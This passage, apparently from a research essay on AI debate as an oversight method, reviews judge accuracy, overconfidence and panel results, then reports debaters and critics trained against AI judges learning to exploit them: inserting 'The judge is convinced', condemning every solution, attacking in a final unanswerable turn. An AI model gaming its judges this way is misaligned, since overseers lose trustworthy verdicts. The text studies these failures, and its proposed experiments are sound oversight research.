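| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped in both studies, but 30% to 42% of the verdicts were still wrong. If a judge gave one of these wrong verdicts at a leaf, the theorems would treat it as true.

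Judges' more confident judgments were more often correct, but the judges were overconfident. Carro and colleagues pooled the judgments that people made after debates, of which 61.3% were correct. Among those with a confidence of at least 75, 74.0% were correct. Raising the cut-off to 85 left only 27.6% of the judgments and improved accuracy only to 75.0%. If the ratings were calibrated probabilities, at least 85% of those judgments would have been correct. When people heard only one side, from a single adviser, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while their accuracy fell slightly.

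Rahman and colleagues scored confidence with the quadratic rule. The average penalty was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with one adviser. Someone who gave 50% every time would score 0.25, so even the debate judges did only slightly better. They were most overconfident when their confidence was above 80%. The scale may be part of the problem in both studies, since a person guessing between two answers might report a confidence of 10 and still be right half the time.

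Carro and colleagues' results also show the difference between random error and shared bias. Judges who began with a false general belief, for example that nobody has built a working supersonic aircraft, improved from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy, still worse than guessing. The researchers then grouped judgments in threes and took a majority vote. Groups in which most people held the true belief reached 83.3% accuracy after the debate, compared with 41.7% for groups in which most held the false one. Giving confident people more weight raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 65.3%, a difference of two groups out of 72.

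Panels of AI judges had similar trouble. When all the judges were copies of one model, expanding the panel from three to seven didn't reliably improve accuracy. When the copies discussed the case, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from five models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of variety helped.

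### When debaters learn the judge's weaknesses

The debaters in those two studies did not train against their judges. Experiments that did include training used AI judges, and the debaters learned to exploit them. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a model without an opponent learned to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced". This problem was worse with a weaker judge. When the model could answer its critic, its accuracy with the weaker judge rose almost to the level it reached with the stronger judge without a reply. The weaker judge's reliability still declined at about the same rate during training, from a lower starting point.

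Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment on competition mathematics in which one model proposed a solution and another criticised it. The solutions became more accurate during training, but the weaker judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In one format, it first agreed with a solution and then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. A system can therefore improve while the verdicts that train it get worse, at least for a while. But a critic that can talk a judge out of a correct leaf would be a greater problem in a recursive debate, where the judge's verdict on each leaf matters directly.

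An opponent can also make a judge less careful. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution, and the judge checked the work much less often when there was a critic. It summarised the critic's opinion instead of verifying it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

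### Judgments that nobody has collected

None of these experiments asked judges for linked probabilities, such as ratings for A, for B and for "A and B". Carro and colleagues came closest by asking people about a general belief as well as a specific statement. Before the debate, the two answers matched only 67% of the time. Some mismatches were contradictions, such as believing both that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft and that a US ban constrained an existing market for supersonic flights. But people didn't rate their confidence in the general belief, so the answers don't show how incoherent their probabilities were.

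AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* proposes testing prover-estimator debate with human participants and running experiments on how small changes in people's answers affect a protocol's outcome. It also includes the questions of whether giving more weight to confident or well-calibrated judges would improve training, and whether judges should have more time or discuss their answers. It does not specifically propose collecting linked probabilities about claims that an adversary has chosen.

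Such an experiment would need material for which the researchers know the truth, for example programs in which they have planted some of the faults and tested for the rest. For each false root claim, an adversary who has seen the judge's earlier answers would choose the subclaims and their wording. For comparison, a neutral person would choose subclaims for the same root. Judges would then answer questions like these, spaced far enough apart that they could not simply calculate one answer from another:

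- How likely is A? How likely is B?
- How likely is it that A and B are both true?
- If A is true, how likely is B? And if A is false?
- If A and B are both true, how likely is the root claim?

The researchers would ask some questions twice to measure random error, and ask some in different words to measure the effect of wording. They would compare the answers with the truth over many claims to detect systematic bias. To check the conditional probabilities, they would look at how often B was true when A was true, and how often B was true when A was false. They could then combine the same answers by adding doubts, by multiplying probabilities, by using a Bayesian network, and by coherentizing the answers first, and see which method gave the most accurate probability for the root claim.

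The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose claims that judges rate at 90% are true 90% of the time when a neutral person chooses them and 85% of the time when an adversary does. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 700 such claims from each source, and more if the same judges rated many of them. They would also need true root claims, to measure how often a method that resists the adversary rejects honest arguments.

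Because the truth would be known, the results would also give an estimate of ε for questions that an adversary chooses, which Irving's proposal lacks. A debater that trained longer against the same judges might still find questions that those judges get wrong more often.
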